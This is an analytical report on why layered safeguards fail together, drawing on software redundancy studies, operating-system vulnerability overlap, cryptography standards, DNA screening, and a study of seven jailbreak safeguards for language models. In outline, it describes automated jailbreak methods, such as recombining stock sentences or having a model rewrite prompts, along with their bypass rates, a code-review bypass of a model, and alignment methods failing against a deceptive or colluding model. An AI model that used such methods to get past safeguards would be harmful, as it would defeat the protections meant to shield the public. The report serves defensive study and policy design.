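Engineers who build safety-critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and act on the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They had students at two American universities write versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave all the students the same written requirements and told them not to discuss the project with one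 another.

Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. The programs were reliable, and in a million further tests six never failed and the worst failed just under 1% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight programs failed together.

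Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form. Several students tested whether this angle was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on the input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their average rate of joint failure across all inputs is

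E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder for everyone, programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never speak to each other.

The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and that each of two safeguards misses 73% of the hard requests and 3% of the others. Each safeguard then misses 10% of all harmful requests. If their failures were independent, 1% of harmful requests would get past both, but in this example 5.4% do. A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce this to 3.9%, not the 0.1% expected under independence. An attacker who knows which requests are hard will send only those, and 53%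 of them will get past the first two safeguards.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies, so they calculated the effect for distributions they thought plausible. In one example, using five versions instead of one cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have cut it more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

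AI coding agents can now write many versions of a program cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by five agents, using a range of models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. The most common mistake was again in geometry. When the task called for the smallest circle containing three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

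Even so, using several programs helped. Single programs averaged 387 failures, while groups of three that voted on the answer averaged 131. Voting prevented most of the failures from the worst program, which failed 10,469 times on its own. It was much less effective against mistakes the programs shared. Some groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs failed on the same inputs.

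Any single AI safeguard can usually block a request, even if all the others would allow it. This makes it harder for a harmful request to get through, but every safeguard can also block a harmless one by mistake.

### Flaws in different operating systems

*Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) found much less overlap between security flaws in different operating systems. It examined 2,270 vulnerabilities reported in 11 systems between 1994 and 2011 and counted how many each pair of systems had in common.

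| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 and 495 | 10 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 |

The systems that shared the most flaws came from the same family and reused much of the same code. Flaws that affected several families were often in networking software. The most widespread of these affected six systems and was in how they handled TCP, a standard that computers use to exchange data over the internet.

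The students in the 1986 experiment wrote their own code but still had to solve the same difficult geometry. Writing software separately keeps teams from copying one another's mistakes, but a difficult problem can still cause errors in all of their programs.

The two studies also measured different things. Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which programs failed together, while Garcia and colleagues counted flaws in a public database. That database probably misses some shared flaws, since Garcia and colleagues found signs on vendors' websites that a few flaws affected more systems than the database listed. An attacker who can't use the same flaw on two systems may still be able to break into both with a different flaw on each.

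AI safeguards can share both kinds of weakness. Two classifiers trained from the same base model may inherit the same flaws, like Windows 2000 and Windows 2003. Even classifiers with nothing else in common have to classify the same hard cases, such as a question about how a virus spreads, which could come from a student or a terrorist.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past two safeguards, and r is the correlation between their failures on the same inputs. The share that gets past both is

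p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If attackers get past each of two safeguards 10% of the time, and the correlation between the safeguards' failures is r, the probability that they get past both is 0.01 + 0.09r. That is 1% if the failures are independent and 5.5% if r is 0.5. If r is 1, the safeguards always fail together, so the second adds no protection.

If two safeguards each fail against 10% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both. That is more than five times the 1% expected if the safeguards failed independently. But adding the second safeguard still cuts the breach rate from 10% to 5.5%, which may well be worthwhile.

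The correlation can also be negative. If no attack gets past both of these safeguards, r is about −0.11, and the pair stops more attacks than it would if the safeguards failed independently. A developer could aim for this by designing one safeguard to catch what the other misses.

### Seven safeguards on two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) write in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that nobody had measured, before their study, whether any two safeguards for language models miss different attacks. They tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, using 100 harmful tasks. Most of their results come from Vicuna because attacks on Llama succeeded too rarely to give precise results.

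Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people might mean by the "diversity" of safeguards. The first is whether an attacker who writes a separate prompt for each safeguard succeeds at the same harmful tasks against each one. The second is whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards, which the formula describes. The third is how often an attacker gets past the complete set.

How often two safeguards fail on the same task can differ greatly from how often they fail on the same prompt. Suppose an attacker gets a request for bomb instructions past a text filter by writing it fluently, and past a classifier by disguising its purpose. Both safeguards have then failed on the same task, but perhaps neither prompt would get past both, much as a jailbreak for one provider's model may fail on another's. The attacker would still have to find a prompt that is both fluent and disguised.

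Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack was a program that puts stock sentences in front of a harmful request, keeps the combinations that work best and recombines them over 30 generations. They ran it three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which tasks succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, because some tasks are much easier than others to get a model to perform. The correlation between two safeguards would have to be clearly higher than that before anyone could attribute it to the safeguards themselves.

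None of the 21 pairs formed by the seven safeguards failed independently. The 15 pairs without the guard classifier had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five of these exceeded the 0.62 average by at most 0.026, which is too little to mean anything because the three comparisons behind that average differed by up to 0.094. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each task succeeded on the unprotected model, the average correlation of the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that systems fail together largely because some inputs are hard for all of them.

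The six pairs that include the guard classifier had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but this doesn't show that the classifier fails on different tasks from the other safeguards. The recombining attack succeeded 3% of the time against the classifier and 72% of the time against a filter that blocks improbable text. With success rates this far apart, the correlation would be only about 0.11 even if every task that got past the classifier also got past the filter, and that is what Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for this pair.

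They also gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The text filter and one of two probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity, blocked none of them. Each therefore had the same 73.5% breach rate as the unprotected model, and the correlation between the two safeguards was 1. If they had failed independently, only 54% of the prompts would have got past both, but 73.5% did.

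The study is therefore inconclusive about whether good safeguards fail independently. The failures were not independent, with a correlation of about 0.62, but task difficulty could explain most of the overlap. The experiment also provides little evidence about how different safeguards fail together, because several of them blocked almost nothing.

### A different attack changes the ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its prompts. This rewriting attack typically used 24 prompts per task, compared with 720 for the recombining attack. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Vicuna.

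| Safeguard | What it does | Recombining attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Text filter | Blocks text the model considers improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Anomaly test | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | Reads the internal activity at a later stage | 73% | 21% |
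| Refusal prompt | Gives the model instructions that encourage refusals | 75% | 7% |
| Altered copies | Answers four altered copies of a request and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | Judges requests and answers with a separate model | 3% | 19% |

The guard classifier stopped nearly all the recombining attacks but made little difference to the rewriting attack, which succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the attacks more search time against safeguards than against the unprotected model. They think the classifier flagged the stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while the rewriting attack made the request itself look harmless.

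The refusal prompt did nothing against the recombining attack but cut the rewriting attack's success rate to 7%. A developer who tested only the recombining attack might have kept the guard classifier and dropped the refusal prompt. This is a good reason to use several layers even if most do little against any particular attack. It also means a regulator can't judge a set of safeguards by the number of layers or by the results of a single attack.

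### Attacking the complete set

When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the recombining attack against all seven safeguards together, it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 3% against the guard classifier alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six helped. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against those six together, compared with 65% against the best of them alone, so adding five safeguards to the best one removed about an eighth of the successful attacks. Four pairs they tested did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair.

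The six safeguards also did worse together than their separate results suggested. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, only 47% of tasks succeeded against all six. On Llama, the breach rate predicted from the separate results was 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to the way safeguards affect one another.

Chance probably explains much of the gap on Vicuna. Two runs of the recombining attack on the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on the same task only about 67% of the time. Counting only the tasks that succeed in both runs would therefore make even two useless safeguards seem to block some attacks. Nearly the same thing happened with the two probes, whose separate results predicted a breach rate of 67%, while the measured rate for the pair was 75%.

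Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, at least one caused a refusal for 60% of the requests. With all seven in place, the model refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. Chance can't explain these results, because the researchers didn't search for these requests and got the same result in all three runs. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions and the altered-copies safeguard changes the wording of the request, so using both can produce refusals that neither causes alone.

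The 60% would have been 81% if the safeguards had caused refusals independently. Overlap weakens protection against attacks, but it helps with harmless requests, because adding a second safeguard that blocks the same ones inconveniences customers little. The 83% is much higher than most providers would see in ordinary use, because the harmless requests in the test resembled harmful ones.

Layering may still be useful. On Llama, the complete set of seven safeguards stopped all 300 attempts, though the attack succeeded only 15% of the time on the unprotected model and 1.3% of the time against the guard classifier alone. The results show that a provider should attack the complete set, because testing the safeguards separately can make the set look safer and less restrictive than it is.

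Stronger safeguards would protect people better but make shared failures harder to measure. Suppose attacks get past each of two good safeguards 1% of the time, and the correlation between their failures is 0.5. Attacks would get past both about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times the rate if the failures were independent. But in a study of 100 attempts, there would be about a 60% chance that none got past both. Researchers couldn't tell from that result whether the safeguards failed independently or the study had included too few attacks.

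### Choosing layers that fail differently

Improving each safeguard separately may not improve the pair. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks. Both miss the same 2%, and each misses another 8% that the other catches. Their developers use the same required test, which happens to reveal all the attacks that only one classifier misses, and they fix those weaknesses. Each classifier now misses only 2% of attacks, but an attacker can still get past both 2% of the time, and the correlation between their failures has risen from 0.11 to 1. A regulator could wrongly conclude that the developers had made things worse if it looked only at the correlation, or that they had made the pair much safer if it looked only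 at each classifier's miss rate.

Developers could instead measure whether a checker misses the mistakes it needs to catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI models that write and check software, proposes comparing how often a checker misses flaws in one model's code with how often it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses 30% of that model's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, so it is a poor choice for checking that model. A ratio below 1 would mean that the checker misses that model's flaws less often than it misses others.

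Such measurements may become more important. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that AI models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. One AI model may then be less useful for checking another, even if both have improved. So the paper also recommends different kinds of checks, such as mathematical proofs and programs that detect unsafe use of memory. To limit AI misuse, a provider might add identity checks or limits on new accounts, which don't depend on a classifier labeling a request correctly. An attacker with a stolen identity could get past these checks but would still have to get past the classifier.

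Alignment techniques, which developers use to make a model pursue the aims they intend, can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai examine which of seven conditions could make each of seven such techniques fail. Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory and highly uncertain.

They conclude that the techniques easiest to add to today's models share nearly all of their failure conditions. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, train it on another AI's ratings, or use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three methods could fail if the model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' aims, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing one. A developer could use all three to satisfy a rule requiring several alignment techniques, yet have little protection against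 a deceptive model.

Dung and Mai think that debate and representation engineering would complement each other better. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model unless the two systems collude. In representation engineering, developers find and change patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. This technique doesn't require a second AI to collude with, but a model that has already learned to deceive might trick the developers. Both techniques could still fail if the model behaves well in training and badly in new situations.

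Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely any of these conditions is, so their comparison can't supply a value of r for the formula. Two techniques that share one likely failure condition could be more likely to fail together than two that share five very unlikely ones.

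## Whether shared scrutiny repairs a control faster than attackers exploit it

Thousands of researchers may examine a control that everyone uses, and if one of them reports a flaw, a single repair can protect every user. People who favor common controls therefore expect public attacks to make those controls stronger. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in encryption should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to change after new discoveries. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, wants researchers to be careful about how they disclose dangerous findings, without slowing the research.

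The argument depends on who finds a flaw first and how long the repair takes. Suppose that friendly researchers find a flaw at an average rate of F per year, attackers find it at a rate of A, and a repair reaches users R years after a friendly researcher reports it. If both groups search independently at constant rates, the chance that the repair arrives before any attacker finds the flaw is

F/(F + A) × e^(−AR)

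The fraction is the chance that a friendly researcher finds the flaw first. The rest of the formula is the chance that no attacker finds it during the repair. The table assumes that friendly researchers search three times as effectively as attackers.

| Friendly and hostile search | Repair takes 18 days | Repair takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| F = 3, A = 1 | 71% | 28% |
| F = 6, A = 2 | 68% | 10% |

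A government that makes a control compulsory will probably attract more friendly researchers and more attackers. If both groups' search rates double, friendly researchers still find a flaw first 75% of the time, but attackers are more likely to find it during the repair. More scrutiny is a poor substitute for quick repair, because with A at 2 and a repair that takes a year, even unlimited friendly scrutiny would give at most a 14% chance of fixing a flaw before attackers find it.

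### How cryptographers choose a standard

Cryptography has the longest record of public attack on common controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses many encryption standards through open competitions. Teams publish complete designs, anyone may try to break them, and NIST drops the weak ones over several rounds. NIST adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) this way in 2001.

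In 2016 NIST asked for designs that could resist quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. It accepted 69 and in 2022 chose four to standardize. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six public conferences on the designs between 2018 and 2025. Competing teams had good reason to attack one another's work, and a broken candidate did little damage because hardly anyone relied on it yet.

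Some candidates failed late in the competition. SIKE had reached the fourth round when researchers broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. The competition worked in that case, but SIKE had already survived years of expert review, so the long period without a successful attack was weak evidence of its strength.

In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, its main standard for general encryption (NIST, 2025). Both let two computers agree on a secret key over a public network. ML-KEM relies on hard problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HQC relies instead on error-correcting codes, which people normally use to recover garbled messages, so it would probably remain secure if someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems.

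HQC was the only one of four fourth-round candidates that NIST chose to standardize. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that the aim was to "augment and diversify" NIST's methods for agreeing on keys. HQC needs more computing resources than ML-KEM, and NIST told organisations to keep moving to ML-KEM instead of waiting for HQC. NIST thus kept ML-KEM as the common control and added HQC as a different one in reserve.

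A regulator could hold a similar competition for AI classifiers, but would have trouble making it as open. Cryptographers can publish a design because its security depends only on keeping the key secret. If a company published its classifier, attackers could test millions of requests on their own computers without anyone noticing. A broken cipher is also easier to recognise than a failed classifier. An attack on a cipher either recovers the key or doesn't, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help a terrorist.

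### AI finds flaws that reviewers missed

HAWK, a candidate for a NIST standard on digital signatures, had survived two years and two rounds of review when Anthropic tested it with the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack cut the expected work to recover a key from HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove many of HAWK's advantages.

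The researcher who directed the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. An attacker with $100,000 and a similar model might have found the same flaw. Cheap AI research therefore raises both F and A, and defenders gain only if they search first or repair faster.

People also have to check what AI finds. Anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but an attack on a weakened version of AES was harder for Anthropic's researchers to check. The model took a week to develop the attack, which was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a computer-checked proof helps only if people have stated the right theorem, and judging whether they have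 often takes an expert.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for digital signatures. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that using this attack to break the encryption now in use would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. Existing attacks need far less computation but are still too slow to be practical. However, Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run.

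Anthropic had shared drafts with the government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, expected others to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten real systems. The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards because quantum computers could break the old systems far more easily. It also wanted NIST to standardize more designs based on different ideas, even if they were somewhat less efficient.

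In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said each had discovered flaws in encryption methods currently used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have been there from the start. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had promptly told the US government, and they withheld how they found the flaws and the exact dates of discovery.

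Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. An executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). If attackers would need four years on average to find such a weakness, they have about a 12% chance of finding it within six months, but a 53% chance within three years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them after finding a method, so a later repair won't protect messages already sent.

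Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the backup, HQC, is also unfinished while agencies press everyone to move to lattice standards. NIST never promised the HQC standard before 2027, but it took more than eight years from its first call for designs to choose HQC. For now, CIRG encourages organisations to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. A well-designed combination stays secure as long as at least one of the schemes does.

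### A repair for DNA screening

Many companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests against known dangerous sequences. In 2025 most countries did not require these checks, and the companies that ran them voluntarily relied on a small number of screening tools. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., Science, 2025) tested whether AI could help someone get past these tools.

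Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, and colleagues used publicly available AI software to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants that might still work like the originals. The four screening tools they tested reliably caught the original proteins, but several missed many of the variants, and the least effective missed more than three quarters. The researchers didn't make any of the variants, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

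The researchers treated the result like a newly discovered software vulnerability. They told the tools' makers and government officials in confidence, and spent about ten months helping to develop and test repairs before publishing. After the repairs, the tools caught 72% of all the variants on average, and 97% of those the researchers considered most likely to work. The researchers gave sensitive data to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see it.

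The four tools were different products, but they shared a weakness because they all looked for similarity to known sequences. Their makers could use the same research to repair them without all adopting the same tool. This is good evidence for sharing information about attacks, but it doesn't show that everyone needs to run the same control.

About 3% of the most worrying variants still got through. If each order had an independent 3% chance, someone who placed 23 orders would have an even chance of getting at least one through, although a company could become suspicious long before then. Newer design software may also produce variants that the repaired tools catch less often, and the repair does nothing at companies that don't screen orders. Since making a dangerous protein takes more than ordering DNA, few people were likely to exploit the flaw in those ten months. Developers would have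 much less time to fix a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

### The Claude Fable 5 order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5's release, the US government issued an order barring foreign nationals from using it and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality reliably, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which was essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had exposed a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, companies would have to stop releasing new models.

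Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the evidence it later gave mostly supports it. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that the model had also written code to exploit one vulnerability, but every other model it tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The order did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which could also find the vulnerabilities. It bound only one company, so an attacker who wanted this kind of help could still get it elsewhere.

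The controls ended 18 days after they began, once Anthropic had trained its new classifier. That was quick compared with the DNA repair. Anthropic says it blocks over 99% of attempts, but that figure covers only the reported technique, not the variations an attacker would probably try next. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

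The company gave no figure for the additional false refusals in routine coding. If programmers sent Fable 5 ten million harmless requests a day and the new classifier blocked another 0.1% of them, there would be 10,000 more false refusals a day. The programmers would usually still get an answer, but from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. If every provider had to install the same classifier, both the repair and the false refusals would reach all their users.

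False refusals can also hinder friendly scrutiny. Before the order, several independent organisations said they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every prompt. A provider can give trusted testers a version with fewer safeguards, but then they aren't testing the version the public uses.

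In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Attackers outside the company can't practise on a model they can't use, so A stays close to zero while friendly testers search for flaws. But the pause covers only one company. If its competitors keep releasing equally capable models, attackers will lose less from the pause than Anthropic's customers do.

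### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity, which the industry had no common way to measure. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from 0 (no real concern) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

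| What assessors score | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers more than existing tools do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, it gets a 0 whatever its other scores would have been.

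To show how the score can change, the draft uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious. Today the same answer would score 0, because ordinary security scanners can find the flaw.

Anthropic says the technique that led to the June order gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. If so, it would probably score 0, yet the government considered it serious enough to restrict the model. A common scale could prevent such a disagreement only if both sides agreed on how much capability a jailbreak adds, and a company that scores jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to understate it.

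The scale could also underrate failures of a shared control. The breadth score covers the kinds of attack a jailbreak makes possible, not the number of providers whose safeguards it defeats. A technique that defeats one company's classifier could therefore score the same as one that defeats a required classifier at ten companies. Assessors may raise the level for risks that the four scores miss, but counting the affected providers from the start would be better.

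### When the repair causes the failure

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. It often sends customers small updates so that the software can detect new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

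CrowdStrike's investigation traced the crash to a mismatch between the update and the software already on customers' computers. The update referred to a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. A bug in the program CrowdStrike used to check updates had let this one through.

The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started, so they couldn't download a correction. Often somebody had to go to each machine and delete the faulty file by hand. Macs and Linux computers kept running because the update was only for Windows.

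CrowdStrike's customers had good reason to want fast updates, because a delay leaves every computer open to a new attack for longer. But if the company had sent the faulty update to only 1% of the affected computers and waited a few hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since begun releasing such updates in stages and letting customers decide when to install them.

The harm from waiting depends on whether attackers already know the flaw. If they would need six months on average to find it, a six-hour delay gives them only about a 0.14% chance of doing so. If they are already using it, every hour of delay does harm. A single deadline for all repairs would be too slow in the second case or needlessly risky in the first.

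AI providers usually run classifiers on their own servers, so they could undo a bad update much more easily than CrowdStrike's customers could. But they would still have to decide whether to let every request through or stop the service when a classifier stops working. If ten providers used the same classifier and installed the same bad update, all ten could lose their protection or their service within minutes. Each provider could reduce this risk by first testing the update on a small share of its own traffic.

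### When scrutiny helps

The four cases differ in how quickly somebody could repair the control and what people could use in the meantime.

| Case | Who found or caused the problem | Time to repair | Did the repair cover related problems? | What could people use instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography in use | Anthropic and OpenAI found it | Months to years | Probably, since the new standards use different mathematics | The new standards |
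| DNA screening | Researchers found it | About ten months | Partly | No tool known to be free of the weakness |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers found it | 18 days | Unknown | Less capable models |
| CrowdStrike | The company caused it | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, but days to restore many computers | It added checks and staged releases | Computers the update didn't affect |

Public scrutiny helps only if people who find flaws report them. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. The draft severity scale gives a technique a lower discoverability score if the finder keeps it confidential. A regulator could also legally protect researchers who report in good faith. But if the regulator takes a product off the market after every minor report, companies will have less reason to invite outsiders to look for flaws.

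A repair also has to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaw widely. The regulator could let providers install urgent repairs first and explain them afterwards, if they release the repairs in stages and can reverse them. For a required classifier, it might set a repair deadline based on severity, such as a day for a jailbreak already in use and a month for one that only its finder knows.

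A repair should block the attack method, not just the reported examples. Otherwise attackers can use the same method to make new ones. For example, they could rerun the automated procedure that the UK AI Security Institute used against two companies' classifiers. Suppose a provider blocks 99% of the prompts in a report but only 40% of new prompts made with the same method. Most of an attacker's new prompts would still succeed. Testers should therefore check the repair on prompts the provider didn't train on, either held back during training or generated afterwards.

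Some flaws can't be repaired quickly, so users need a working replacement ready in advance. Otto's report on the National Security Agency's advice says that officials put as much weight on being able to replace encryption as on its strength. A provider could run a second classifier, built with different methods, in the background on a sample of requests. The provider would then learn how many harmful requests the second classifier misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, and could switch to it on the day someone defeats the first.

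## What diversity costs and when it pays

Every additional control, even a classifier kept only in reserve, costs money to build, test and maintain. Diversity also has other drawbacks, such as blocking more harmless requests. The expense and the drawbacks both depend on where the diversity is, because ten providers that each run one classifier face different problems from one provider that runs ten.

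### Building and testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the trade-offs between different safeguards. A general language model can act as a classifier with little preparation, but the provider pays for its computing time on every request, and users wait longer. A classifier trained for the job runs faster but takes longer to develop. A probe that reads a model's internal activity takes little computing power to run, but the provider generally has to retrain it for each new version of the model.

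Developers also have to test safeguards in combination. Four layers can form 15 combinations and ten can form 1,023, so a provider with many layers can test only some of them. If a regulator needs 300 attempts to check one classifier, it needs 3,000 to check ten different ones, and it must retest a classifier whenever the provider changes it.

Diversity also leaves fewer experts to check each control. In the earlier example, friendly researchers had a 75% chance of finding a flaw in a shared control before attackers did. If they divide their time among four classifiers while the attackers all work on one, their chance of finding a flaw there first falls to 43%. Companies can't easily make up the difference by hiring. Evans and Noro (2026) report in *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* that more than half of European companies had difficulty finding suitable cybersecurity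 staff in 2024.

### The cost of inconsistent rules

Some of the best figures on compliance costs come from American states, which hold federal data on taxpayers, patients and criminal suspects. *Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, compared the security rules that four federal agencies impose on states. Depending on the agency, 49% to 79% of the requirements set a value that conflicted with another agency's. For example, the FBI told states to keep audit records for one year, the tax agency for seven, and the agency that runs Medicare for ten.

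Twenty-four states estimated that they had spent between $43.8 million and $67 million on at least 188 assessments from 2016 to 2018, or roughly $233,000 to $356,000 per assessment. States gave 164 figures for the average staff time for one agency's assessment, and 97 were 301 hours or more. One state had to run several computing environments to satisfy the different agencies. But consistent rules would have saved only part of what the assessments cost.

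Inconsistent assessments are also hard to compare. The tax agency told GAO that it had tried to use other agencies' findings, but they didn't help because those agencies had examined different systems. Private companies face similar problems. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Twenty-five of the regulations require companies to report reviews, audits or assessments, which may differ in scope, depth and method.

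Compliance can take time and money away from security. The OECD's *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations* cites a US government consultation in which some heads of security said they spent 30% to 50% of their time on compliance. Respondents also said complying with several sets of rules for the same risk often left them less to spend on security. They had an interest in lighter regulation, so they may have exaggerated.

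Most of this spending doesn't produce useful diversity. A state that has to keep records for ten years instead of one has more files to store, but an attacker can still get in the same way. The OECD also cites a US advisory committee's finding that many rules and standards require the same or similar controls. A regulator could avoid much of the cost by writing one consistent rule that lets companies choose different controls.

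### False refusals and repairs

When a provider adds a safeguard that differs from its existing ones, the new safeguard may block harmless requests that the others would have allowed, so Alotaibi and Ahmed call a diverse safeguard "the expensive kind". Their complete set of seven safeguards refused 398 of a sample of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them.

Using different classifiers at different providers doesn't have this effect, because each request normally passes through only one provider's classifier. If one classifier wrongly refuses a biology student, the student can try another provider, whereas a shared classifier would refuse the student everywhere. A terrorist who is refused can also try another provider.

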